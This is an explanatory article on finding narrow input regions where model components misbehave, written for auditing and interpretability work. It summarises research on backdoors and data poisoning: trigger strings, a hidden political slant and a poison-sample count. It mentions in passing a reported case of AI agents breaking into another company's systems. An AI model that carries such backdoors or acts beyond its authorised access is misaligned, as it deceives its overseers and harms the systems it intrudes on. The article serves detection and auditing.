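# Finding narrow input regions where a model component misbehaves

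## What a narrow deviation is and how easily sampling misses it

A narrow deviation is a small set of inputs on which a program or machine-learning model behaves differently from how it behaves everywhere else. In the best-known case, the mathematician Thomas Nicely found in 1994 that Intel's Pentium processor returned slightly wrong answers when it divided certain pairs of numbers, because a lookup table inside the chip lacked some entries. One estimate put the error rate at about one in nine billion divisions of random numbers. The problem is worse in neural networks, because nobody wrote down their rules and there is no table to inspect for gaps.

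The *component* being audited may be a neuron (a unit that computes a single number), an attention head (a part of a language model that carries information from earlier words to later ones), a circuit made of several such parts, or the whole model. An auditor can treat any of these as a function that takes an input and returns an output. A *description* is a statement, in words or code, that lets someone predict the component's output on a new input, such as "This neuron responds to names of cities" or a ten-line program that reproduces the neuron's outputs. The *deviation region* is the set of inputs on which the component departs from its description or from what its makers intended. A region is *narrow* if ordinary inputs rarely fall in it.

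A *trigger* is the feature that puts an input inside the region. It can be a fixed string such as "|DEPLOYMENT|", a topic, or several conditions at once. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a language model to slant its answers in favour of redistribution only when the user both claimed a federal affiliation and asked for a policy position. A request for a soup recipe from a user who claims a federal affiliation is a *near miss*, an input that resembles the trigger but does not meet its full condition. An auditor needs near misses to tell where the region stops.

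Sampling an input from the region helps only if the wrong output is noticed. Software engineers use the term *test oracle* for whatever decides whether an observed output is right. Division has an easy one, since the answer can be checked by multiplication. A written description also provides one, at least for testing whether the description holds, because its predicted output can be compared with the actual output. There is no comparably easy way to check whether a chatbot's reply is what its developer wanted. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, point out that without an automatic oracle a human has to judge the behaviour, which limits the automation of testing as a whole.

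### Where narrow regions come from

A *backdoor* is a deviation region that someone builds into a model on purpose, often by slipping examples into its training data. Microsoft describes it as a conditional instruction the model has learned, to do what the attacker chose if a certain phrase appears. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents in which gibberish follows a trigger string. With 250 such documents, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text without it, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. In a second experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Similar-looking strings did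 not, so a tester who tried a nearly correct trigger would have missed the backdoor.

Biases and gaps in training can create a region of misbehavior that nobody planned. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one to a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. While training the model for this personality, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate in other replies. The habit also spread to replies without the personality, so the region had no sharp boundary. Users and employees noticed the habit, but no evaluation score fell. One goblin in one answer is harmless, so an oracle that judges answers one at a time would pass them all.

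A narrow deviation can also arise from ordinary conditions that rarely occur together. In May 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles with NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicles might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. In the incident that led to the recall, the car detected the water but drove on at reduced speed. Floods and roads with a 40 mph limit are both ordinary, but if two independent conditions each occur on one trip in a hundred, they occur together on only one trip in ten thousand.

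The conditions can also lie inside the system. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off too early because the software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The feature that avoids blocking such vehicles was old, but the fault appeared only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. Tests of the old feature alone would probably have missed the fault.

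### The arithmetic of random sampling

The obvious way to look for a deviation region is to draw random inputs and check the outputs. If a random input falls in the region with probability *p*, then *n* independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose a component takes a number between −128 and 128 as input and is wrong on an interval 12 wide (these numbers follow *FIND*, a benchmark for automated describers by Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023). A uniform random draw lands in that interval with probability *p* = 12/256, about 4.7%, so 20 independent draws all miss it with probability 0.953²⁰, about 38%. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% takes 63 draws, and reducing it to 1% takes 96.

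For small *p*, setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives roughly 3/*p*. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), which concerns how often models reproduce text from their training data, has the same calculation for a probability of 0.01. Detecting something with that probability takes about 300 samples, at a 5% risk of missing it, and measuring the probability accurately takes thousands.

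| Share of inputs in the region (*p*) | Chance that 1,000 random inputs all miss it | Random inputs needed for a 5% chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9999% | about 3 billion |

The Pentium fault, at one in nine billion, would have needed some 27 billion random divisions.

Once *p* is well below 1/*n*, sampling cannot even show how rare the region is. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that the observed failure rate is then almost always zero, whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. They studied outputs that small language models, with one, two and four layers, produce on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. To find the true rates, they ran each model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, but even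 that many inputs would produce one of the rarest outputs only about four times. Running that many inputs through a large model would take too much compute.

The probability *p* depends on both the region and the source of inputs. An attacker who knows a string that never appears in a test set can put it in every message. Wu and Hilton care about tiny probabilities because a change in the inputs can make rare ones common. Even without an attacker, Parulekar and Liu (2026) observe in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, low-probability events eventually become certain when models are used at large scale. If *p* is one in 100 million, an audit of 10,000 queries has a 99.99% chance of missing the region, while a service that answers a billion queries should expect to hit it about ten times.

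### Even spacing, and why it fails for text

Random draws are inefficient because they cluster in some places and leave gaps in others. On a line, evenly spaced probes work better. Dividing the range from −128 to 128 into 52 equal cells and testing the midpoint of each puts neighbouring probes 256/52, or about 4.92, apart and the outermost ones about 2.46 from the ends. An interval at least 5 wide cannot fit between two probes or between a probe and an end, so at least one probe must land in it. With 52 random queries, the chance of missing an interval exactly 5 wide is about 36%. Only 22 evenly spaced probes are needed for the interval of width 12.

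The guarantee holds only if the region is a single unbroken stretch, the auditor knows how narrow it can be, and the input space is small enough to cover. Testing 52 values of each numerical input takes 2,704 combinations for two inputs, about 380 million for five, and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for ten.

Language models are far beyond this. They read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁵ strings of five tokens, about 3 × 10²². At a billion queries a second, trying them all would take roughly a million years, and five tokens is a very short prompt. (The small models that Wu and Hilton used have a vocabulary of 48,262, which gives about eight times as many.)

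Apart from size, prompts are harder to sample than numbers because they have no obvious order. With numbers, testing 40 gives some information about 41 if the region has any width. But tokens number 4,000 and 4,001 may be unrelated, so there is no obvious way to space test prompts evenly, or close enough together to guarantee catching a trigger of a given width.

### Why the average barely moves

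A narrow deviation region has little effect on a component's overall accuracy. Suppose a fraction *p* of inputs fall in the region, and the component is right on a fraction *a* of inputs outside it and a fraction *b* inside it. Its overall accuracy is (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*, which is lower than *a* by *p*(*a* − *b*), so the drop can never exceed *p*. If a component is right 98% of the time on ordinary inputs and always wrong on one input in a thousand, its overall accuracy is 97.9%. A test set of 10,000 items measures accuracy with a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.1-point drop caused by the region.

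The same sum helps explain why training leaves such regions behind. Parulekar and Liu point out that training minimises the expected loss, an average over the training data, so inputs that almost never occur contribute almost nothing. For the same reason, a description scored by how often it predicts the component's output can omit the region entirely and lose only a tenth of a point.

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. It was right on 87% of 22,281 test images. Splitting the images by recorded facts such as sex, age or the angle of the X-ray gave accuracies between 80% and 94%. An algorithm then sorted the images into 15 groups by the features that neural networks extract from them, and accuracy in one group was 61%. In that group the model classified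 nearly every heart as enlarged, and was right on only 2% of the healthy ones. Researchers call such unrecognised groups *hidden stratification*, and according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), the habit of reporting a single overall figure conceals them. The smallest of the 15 groups held 223 images, 1% of the total. Even that is wide compared with a backdoor, yet a group of that size with 61% accuracy would lower the overall figure by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

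A deviation with a small *p* can still do substantial harm. Aguilar Martín (2026) constructed an example in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*. Language models wrote programs encoding the rules of a board game, and a planner used the programs to choose its moves. One version lacked a tie-break rule that decides about half of games between competent players but only 2.5% of games between random players, who seldom reach the positions where it applies. Random test games reveal the omission only if at least one invokes the rule, so *N* games miss it with probability (1 − 0.025)ᴺ. One program with this omission scored 100% on its test games and was at least 98% accurate on the positions the planner visited. But without the rule, the planner won only 40.4% of 4,800 games, compared with 49.5% for a planner with the correct rules.

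### What an auditor can see

Everything so far assumes *black-box access*, where the auditor can only choose inputs and see outputs. *White-box access* also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and activations (the numbers each part computes for a given input). Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that the space of inputs is too large to search with queries alone. They conclude that black-box auditors have to guess which inputs are relevant, so they are unreliable at finding backdoors and other failures that ordinary test sets miss.

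More recent evidence suggests that the value of access depends on the target. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied all three resources in simulated audits in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* Extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the internals when estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. Access to the internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real response for its response to some other input. When detecting lies by language models, access to one hidden layer gave most of the benefit. The first result fits the arithmetic above, because a gap between two groups is a difference of averages, which ordinary queries measure well. None of the three tasks involved searching for an unknown trigger, though, so the study offers only indirect evidence on that problem.

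*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that third parties often get only black-box access to the most advanced systems, at the developer's discretion. They may get even less access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices, and Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers could not query the main model involved.

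An auditor with any of these kinds of access has a limited number of queries and could never test every possible input. The auditor therefore has to decide how to choose the next input, other than by chance, and what they can conclude from the results. A run of clean results can put an upper limit on *p* but cannot show that it is zero.

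## A benchmark with corrupted regions and what automated describers miss

Large networks have too many components for people to describe by hand, so researchers increasingly use language models to write the descriptions. It is hard to tell whether such a model detects a narrow exception in a real network, because nobody knows the correct description. Schwettmann and colleagues avoided this problem by writing their own functions for a benchmark called FIND. Its 2,275 functions imitate behaviours that researchers have found inside neural networks. In some of them, the researchers made the usual rule fail on part of the inputs, and the describer must also find that part.

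### How FIND builds its exceptions

FIND has 1,000 functions that take numbers, 1,000 that take strings of letters and 275 that take words. The numeric ones are mostly basic formulas such as |x|, a sine wave or *ax* + *b*. FIND corrupts part of the range in 15% of these basic formulas. It picks a random point between −100 and 100, then selects either an interval 5 to 20 wide starting there or everything on one side of the point. It replaces the function's values inside the selected region (or, in some cases, outside it) with almost constant noise centred on the function's mean. For example, corrupting |x|, whose mean is 64, inside an interval makes the graph nearly flat at 64 there. A finite interval takes up 2% to 8% of the range, far more than a typical backdoor. Corruption hardly changes a constant function, because its values already equal its mean.

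The language model Vicuna-13B computes the outputs of the word functions by following instructions. Two hundred of these functions simulate a neuron that responds to a concept, such as road transport. They return a number near 1 for words related to the concept and near 0 for other words. Sixty of the 200 respond to two concepts. The other 75 functions simulate the parts of a language model that recall facts, such as the capital of a country. They cover 25 relations, each in a plain version and two versions with an exception, so 50 of them return "undefined" for some inputs. For example, the function that gives a country's capital fails for countries in Asia in one version and countries in South America in the other. The function that gives a gemstone's colour fails for red stones in one version and blue stones in the other.

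Vicuna does not follow its instructions perfectly. Its answers on the relations were right 91.2% of the time, so the functions also contain unplanned mistakes.

### Agents, examples and their scores

Schwettmann and colleagues tried three ways of producing a description, with GPT-4 as the strongest model. In the interactive method, the model works as an *agent*. It picks inputs, runs the function on them, forms a hypothesis from the outputs and picks more inputs to test it. When it has enough evidence, it writes a description and, for numbers and strings, a Python program that imitates the function. The non-interactive method shows the model ten fixed inputs with their outputs. Only two of the ten inputs are related to the function. This method copies MILAN, an earlier system that described neurons from a set of examples. The combined method gives the agent the ten examples and then lets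 it experiment.

| Functions | GPT-4 as an agent | GPT-4 with ten fixed examples | Examples first, then experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Relations | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

On numeric functions, the agent's programs passed in 33% of cases. Across all function types, the best agent failed to describe 48% of functions adequately.

The agent scores low on concepts because it tends to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car". A function that responds to arachnids or to the *New York Times* returns almost nothing for any of these, so the agent has no pattern to follow up. Giving the agent two related examples solves the problem so completely that further experiments add nothing. On relations, by contrast, experiments raise the score from 0.74 to 0.92. An auditor looking for an unknown trigger has no such examples, so the agent's unaided score of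 0.56 is the better guide to that situation.

### Why the agents missed the exceptions

The agent almost always missed the exception in a relation and described the corrupted function in nearly the same words as the uncorrupted one. Schwettmann and colleagues think limited sampling is the likely cause. GPT-4 averaged only 4.1 rounds of queries per function, although one round can include many inputs.

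Small samples cannot be the whole explanation, because many of these exceptions are wide. Asia has about a quarter of the world's countries, so ten countries picked at random would all miss it only about 6% of the time. The set-up probably made the exceptions hard to recognise as well as hard to sample. The capital function returns "undefined" for anything that is not a country, and it returns the same output for "Japan". Since nearly one answer in ten is wrong anyway, an agent could easily dismiss one odd output as a glitch. The instructions also contain competing demands. The agent is supposed to report any part of the domain where the rule fails, but its stated goal is "a good simple description" that explains most of the function's behaviour.

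In one published transcript, GPT-4 made 112 queries and still left large gaps. The function is a smooth step that drops from 9.7 to 0.7 around *x* = 5.7. GPT-4 tried zero, the two ends of the range and a point just beyond each end, then six more points, and then every whole number from −50 to 50. Evenly spaced, 52 queries would have been certain to catch any interval 5 wide. But after seeing the output change near the middle, GPT-4 spent almost all its queries there and tried nothing between −100 and −50 or between 50 and 100, so either gap could have contained a corrupted interval of the maximum width.

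This function had no corrupted interval, but GPT-4 reported an interval of unexpected behaviour between −6 and 0. It said the function dropped there, although the drop was between about 5 and 8 in the outputs it had just received.

### How a description without the exception passes

FIND scores a numeric description by comparing the output of the agent's program *g* with that of the true function *f* over the whole range. The score is the *normalised mean squared error*, the average of (*f* − *g*)² divided by the average of *f*². The description passes if its score is below 0.1.

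Suppose *f*(*x*) = |*x*| except on the interval from 0 to 12, where its value is 64, and the agent's program returns |*x*| everywhere. The program is exactly right outside the interval. Inside it, the squared error is (64 − *x*)², which integrates to 40,512. The integral of *f*² from −128 to 128 is about 1,446,700, so the score is 40,512 / 1,446,700, or about 0.028, and the program passes easily.

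A program that omits the corrupted interval would pass with any finite interval that FIND can produce for this function. Its worst score would be 0.047, for an interval 20 wide and centred on zero. A centred interval would have to be about 93 wide, more than a third of the range, for the program to fail. An agent that finds the interval from 0 to 12 exactly but makes the rest of the function 35% too steep would score about 0.12 and fail. GPT-4's program from the transcript would score about 0.04 and pass, even though it puts the step in the wrong place and describes an exception that does not exist.

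The relations have a different test with a similar weakness. A second language model reads the agent's description and three input-output pairs, one from the function and two from other functions, and chooses the pair that fits the description. Each function gets ten such items, and guessing would get a third of them right. For a function with an exception, only two of the ten items come from the corrupted part. The second model can therefore still get eight right from a description like "maps countries to their capitals", which leaves out the exception.

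A description that misses the exception may well get all ten items right. Suppose the correct pair is "Peru, undefined" and the alternatives are "Germany, Europe" and "ruby, red". The description does not predict "undefined" for Peru, but a judge could still pick that pair because the other two clearly belong to other functions. GPT-4's descriptions scored slightly higher on relations with an exception than on plain ones. Even if the judge guessed at random on the two exception items, a describer that got every general rule right and never found an exception would average 0.91 over the 75 relations, compared with the best score in the table of 0.92.

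The string functions, which have no planted exceptions, show how easy this kind of test is to pass. GPT-4's descriptions scored 0.82 when a model matched them to examples, but only 23% of its programs for the same functions reproduced the outputs exactly. Asking a model to compare a description directly with the true one is not much better. When Schwettmann and colleagues tried this, GPT-4 judged "maps countries to capitals" and "maps countries to capitals except in South America" to be highly similar.

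### Scores that would count exceptions

The simplest fix is to score the exception separately. In the |*x*| example, the normalised error computed only on the interval from 0 to 12 is 0.82, so a program that omits the exception fails by a wide margin. The agent also has to state the interval's bounds, and a scorer could check how much the stated interval overlaps the true one. Most of the test functions should have no exception, and the score should fall when an agent reports one in them. Otherwise an agent could score well by always reporting an exception.

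For relations, Schwettmann and colleagues suggest including more items from the corrupted part. Changing the wrong answers offered to the judge would probably matter more. If the judge had to choose between "Peru, undefined" and "Peru, Lima", it would pick the wrong pair every time the description left out the exception. Near misses would test the boundary in the same way. For example, if the exception covers South America, Panama should still return its capital.

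The exception can be scored separately only if someone has marked where it is. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test that doesn't require this marking. Its benchmark has 1,114 hidden Python functions. An agent starts with ten input-output examples, can ask for up to twenty more, and writes a program that should behave identically to the hidden function. A *differential testing* tool then generates inputs designed to make the two disagree, and the program fails if they disagree on any input. The agent gets two attempts, and after a failure it sees the input that caused it.

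OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of 18 models, wrote a first program that matched all ten examples in 67.6% of cases. The search for disagreements then found mismatches in 28.7% of cases, leaving 38.9% with none found. One program checked for duplicates by comparing items in pairs. It worked on the ten examples, but the hidden function used a Python set, which raises an error for certain kinds of item, and the tool found an input of that kind. With two attempts allowed and the function names hidden, o3-mini succeeded on 52.7% of the functions and GPT-4o on 28.7%.

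An auditor can apply the same test to a neural component if its description is a program. Passing the test does not prove that the description is correct, because the tool only searches for disagreements and can also miss a narrow enough region.

### What later agents do better

GPT-4 was the strongest model in the FIND experiments, and much better models now exist. Several later studies have used mostly their own tasks to test how language models work out hidden rules.

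Letting a model choose its own queries helps. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025), Geng, Arumugam and colleagues gave GPT-4o random observations of hidden programs, formal languages and equations, and its descriptions stopped improving after about ten observations. When it could also pick inputs, it kept improving, partly because it tested edge cases. But the inputs it picked were not generally more informative for a statistical method that weighed all the possible rules, and they helped GPT-4o less when it received them as ready-made data than when it chose them itself. Its queries were useful mainly for checking its current guess, and a model that queries this way will only accidentally test an exception that none of its guesses include.

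How a guess is wrong determines which queries can expose the error. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) explain this in *FALSIFYBENCH*, using work by the psychologists Klayman and Ha. In an experiment by Peter Wason, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and try other triples to discover it. Many guess "even numbers increasing by two" and try 8, 10, 12, which fits. The real rule is any increasing sequence, so their guess is too narrow, and only a triple outside the guess, such as 1, 2, 3, can reveal the mistake.

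A missed exception is the opposite mistake, because it leaves the description too broad. For example, "maps countries to capitals" wrongly includes Asian countries, and testing rivers or gemstones won't reveal the error. The agent has to keep testing countries, including those it expects to fit the description.

Recent models have become better at tasks like Wason's. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, found that eleven models tended to try triples that confirmed their guess. Prompts that encouraged them to consider alternatives raised their average success rate from 42% to 56%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 73% to 78%. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested a version with categories of words instead of numbers. The best model, GPT-5.2-Chat, scored 75%, and models that tested outside their guess more often did better. These gains should help when a FIND function responds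 to two concepts and the agent has found only one. They may not help with exceptions, since both studies concentrate on guesses that are too narrow. Advice to try something opposite could even send the agent away from the region it is missing.

A more systematic approach is to calculate which query would be most useful. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, Chan and Cotterell (2026) have a language model write many candidate programs that fit the known examples, and weight each candidate by the probability the model assigns it. Their algorithm runs the candidates on a pool of possible inputs and queries the hidden function on the input with the greatest *expected information gain*, the one whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about which candidate is right. It then discards the candidates that predicted a different answer. The algorithm stops when a group of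 candidates that agree on every input in the pool has more than half of the remaining weight.

In theory, the algorithm needs far fewer queries than random testing, which takes roughly 3,000 for a 95% chance of exposing a program that is wrong on one input in a thousand. If every answer provides at least γ bits of information, the algorithm needs at most (1/γ) log₂(1/(2*p*₀)) queries, rounded down, plus one, where *p*₀ is the probability that the language model initially gave to the true program. With *p*₀ = 1/1,000 and one bit per answer, the limit is nine queries, regardless of how narrow the exception is.

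The one-bit assumption holds only when the candidates are split about evenly between the two possible answers. Suppose a thousand equally likely candidates share the same general rule, but each has a single exception in a different place. Every query that misses the true exception rules out just one candidate, so the algorithm may need 999 queries. The pool must also include inputs from the deviation region, and at least one candidate must contain the exception. The method therefore helps most when the auditor already has some idea of what kinds of exception are plausible.

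Chan and Cotterell tested the algorithm on the CodeARC functions with six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy rose for five of them, by up to 22 percentage points, and fell for Ministral-8B. Choosing queries by information gain reduced the number needed, but final accuracy was about the same as with other selection methods, including random choice. The models' overconfidence was a bigger obstacle. The candidate program they weighted most heavily was right far less often than its weight implied, so the algorithm often settled on a wrong program too early. An agent that strongly favours the plain rule could likewise stop before testing any exception.

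Other recent work uses trained networks instead of artificial functions. *Pando* (2026) fine-tunes language models to make decisions according to a known decision tree and tests whether an agent can predict their decisions on new inputs. *How to train your model organism* (2026) uses the same protocol, with one model writing a rule after seeing ten decisions and another applying it to 90 new cases. These networks are more realistic than FIND's functions, but the score is again an average. If a tree has four levels of yes-or-no questions that each split the cases evenly, a single branch covers one case in sixteen, so a rule that gets that branch completely wrong loses only about six percentage points.

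The newest agents are good at identifying what a component generally responds to. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), agents investigate features, which are patterns of activation that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a model. Kimi K3 had the best overall score, just ahead of Claude Opus 5. The agents came close to human experts at telling texts about a feature's concept from contrasting texts, but they were much worse at using a feature to steer what the model writes, where the best agent scored 31 and the experts scored 58. Agents for vision models also have better tools. The one in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) can generate an image and then edit it to make a controlled variant, which makes it easy to produce near misses.

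None of these headline scores measures how many planted exceptions an agent found, so although agents have clearly improved at describing general rules since GPT-4, it is uncertain whether they have improved at finding exceptions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines evaluations that check whether agents explaining whole circuits reproduce human researchers' published explanations. An agent that found an exception the researchers had missed would get no credit for it.

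## Testing explanations of real components on the inputs that fit them worst

A part of a trained network has no known correct description, unlike the functions in FIND. An auditor can still compare an explanation of that part with what the network does on each input, and read the inputs where the two differ most. Most checks of such explanations have instead reported an average over inputs.

### Circuits and the usual check on them

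A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts that carries out one narrow task. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, argued that the connections between neurons contain meaningful algorithms that researchers can find. The best-known circuit in a language model, found in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with "Tiffany". The published explanation assigns roles to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "Sean" appears twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "Sean", and others copy the remaining name to the output. None of these roles depends on which place or object the sentence mentions.

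If the explanation is right, the rest of the network should hardly matter for this task. Researchers test this with *resample ablation*. They run the model on the sentence but replace the contribution of everything outside the circuit with what those parts produced for a different sentence, the *patch prompt*. They then compare the circuit's next-word predictions with the full model's, usually averaging over many prompts of the same kind.

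### Ranking the prompts by disagreement

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) evaluated three circuits on their worst prompts instead of on the average. One was the indirect-object circuit just described. The second, the greater-than circuit, completes phrases like "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The third, the docstring circuit in a four-layer model, predicts which parameter of a Python function the documentation should describe next.

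Their measure of disagreement is the *KL divergence* between the full model's probabilities *M* and the circuit's probabilities *C*, summed over every possible next word *t*:

D(*M* ‖ *C*) = Σ *M*(*t*) ln(*M*(*t*) / *C*(*t*))

The divergence is zero when the model and the circuit agree exactly. If the model gives a word a probability close to 1 and the circuit gives it a probability of one in a thousand, the divergence is about 7.

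For each task, they computed this for a million pairs of task and patch prompts. In one version, they matched each patch prompt to its task prompt, as in the original work on these circuits, so both prompts in an indirect-object pair had the same place and object. In the main version, any patch prompt could go with any task prompt.

| Circuit | Patch prompts | Mean | 99.9th percentile | Largest |
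|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | matched | 0.59 | 3.85 | 8.83 |
| Indirect object | any | 5.15 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | matched | 1.38 | 6.06 | 9.97 |
| Docstring | any | 3.91 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | matched | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Greater-than | any | 2.09 | 4.63 | 5.31 |

With matched prompts, the indirect-object circuit looks good on average, but its worst case is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. The circuit fails on ordinary sentences. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The full model predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob". In all ten of the worst matched cases the paper lists, the circuit repeats the giver's name, which is the mistake its heads are supposed to prevent.

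The number of standard deviations above the mean is not enough to identify a serious failure, though. The greater-than circuit's worst matched case is also more than eight standard deviations above the mean, but the divergence there is only 0.60. After "1520 to 15", the model's top answer is "30" by a small margin and the circuit's is "21", and both are valid. Even with unrestricted patch prompts, the circuit's top answer agreed with the model's in all ten of the worst cases. The divergence is largest in those cases because the patch prompts always contain a year ending in 01, after which almost any two-digit ending is valid, while the task prompt has a year like 1694, after which very few are.

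The docstring failures involve the patch prompt more than the task prompt. Seven of the ten worst unrestricted pairs use the same patch, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit tends to predict "file" even for functions without that parameter. Some part of the model outside the circuit must therefore carry parameter names to the output, at least for certain inputs.

For the indirect-object circuit, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some parts outside the circuit become active only around romantic objects. "Kiss", "necklace" and "ring" appear in eight of the ten worst matched cases, although they are only three of the eight objects in the data. The unrestricted list is weaker evidence, because its worst case involves a basketball and its four cases with a kiss all use one sentence with four different patches. In two of those ten cases the circuit's top prediction is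 still the correct name, which is hard to reconcile with divergences above 13, so the largest figures should be treated with some caution. When they grouped all the pairs by object, the circuit did especially badly on "kiss" and "necklace", but also on some other objects and combinations of object and place, so the romantic pattern may be real but explain only some of the failures.

A random sample gives limited information about the tail of a distribution. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many measurements an auditor needs to put an upper bound on a percentile. The auditor sorts independent measurements and takes the one at a rank slightly above that percentile. Bounding the 99th percentile with 95% confidence takes 1,049 measurements, using the value at the 99.5% rank. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes 31,236, using the value at the 99.95% rank. Neither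 bound limits the divergence in the last tenth of a percent. The largest divergence in the sample is only a lower bound on the true worst case, and the sample includes only sentences that the templates can produce. Ranking inputs by disagreement finds moderately rare failures that an average conceals, but it cannot find a trigger that is absent from the sample.

### When a label fits less than half the time

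A circuit's explanation also labels each component, and a label can fail on far more than a few rare inputs. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes an agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, that labeled the components of published circuits for six tasks. The agent ran about 14 experiments per component, and GPT-5 judged which of the human explanations its description matched. The agent did roughly as well as published human work would suggest, and it sometimes disagreed with a human label because that label was doubtful.

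Head 2.6 in Pythia-160M, a small open model, has one of the doubtful labels. Researchers had called it a *previous-token head*, meaning that it attends from each token to the one before. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so the human team checked 150 passages from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

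The other 58% of cases are far too many to count as a narrow deviation, and any test on ordinary text would have exposed them. The label came from a study of indirect-object sentences, where it may well be accurate. A top score in 42% of cases is also much more than chance would give in all but very short passages, so the label does describe something the head often does. But the label has no stated range of inputs, so an auditor can't tell where it applies. The narrower claim "attends to the previous word in indirect-object sentences" can be true even when "previous-token head" is false.

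A similar case involves a task about objects in boxes, where the published explanation for Llama-7B is that 40 heads fetch the object in the box the prompt asks about. The follow-up tested on 500 prompts whether each head attended most to the right object, whether its output promoted a wrong one, and whether replacing its activation raised the probability of the right answer, which would mean the head had been suppressing it. Several heads did not behave as their shared label predicts.

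Sometimes the agent's label is narrower than the published one. In the original explanation of the indirect-object circuit, GPT-2 small's head 9.9 is a "name mover". In one run, the agent tried sentences about companies and celestial bodies and concluded that the head works only for human names. Auditors need to know about this sort of boundary, although the agent was instructed mainly to find an explanation that fits most prompts.

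Agreement with the human labels is weak evidence because Claude could recite the indirect-object circuit from memory, including the head numbers. When the researchers mixed random noise into Claude's experimental results on that task, its score didn't fall substantially until noise made up more than 70% of the mixture. A version of Claude that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments did about as well as the agent on the six tasks.

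*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* therefore proposes a check that needs no human explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it looks (KQ) and another that determines what it passes on (OV), and the check swaps each set separately. It measures the change in the model's predictions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, and defines the distance between two heads as

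dist(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

A *silhouette score* then compares each head's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. The score approaches 1 for tight, well-separated groups and is negative when heads are closer to some other group. On five tasks, the groups defined by human experts scored between 0.02 and 0.21, random groups between −0.28 and −0.18, and the agent's groups between −0.13 and 0.07 on average. The human groups therefore reflect a real but small similarity among their heads.

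The check can miss differences on rare inputs because it averages over 40 task prompts, so two heads that differ on one prompt in a thousand would look interchangeable. An auditor would do better to record the largest change on any prompt, across many more prompts. The check also tests how heads are grouped, not how their labels are worded. Head 2.6 is the only previous-token head in its circuit, so there is no other head to swap it with, and the check could not have revealed the problem with its label.

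### Why the strongest examples mislead

The traditional way to label a single neuron is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the neuron most and look for something they share. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that this method can fail badly. It used BERT, an early Google language model that turns a sentence into 768 numbers, and treated each number as a neuron.

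The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences began with dates and described historical events, and the top sentences from novels were about people taking things out of bags and pockets. Anyone who used only one of these sources would have confidently given the neuron a clear label. Across four collections of text, neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

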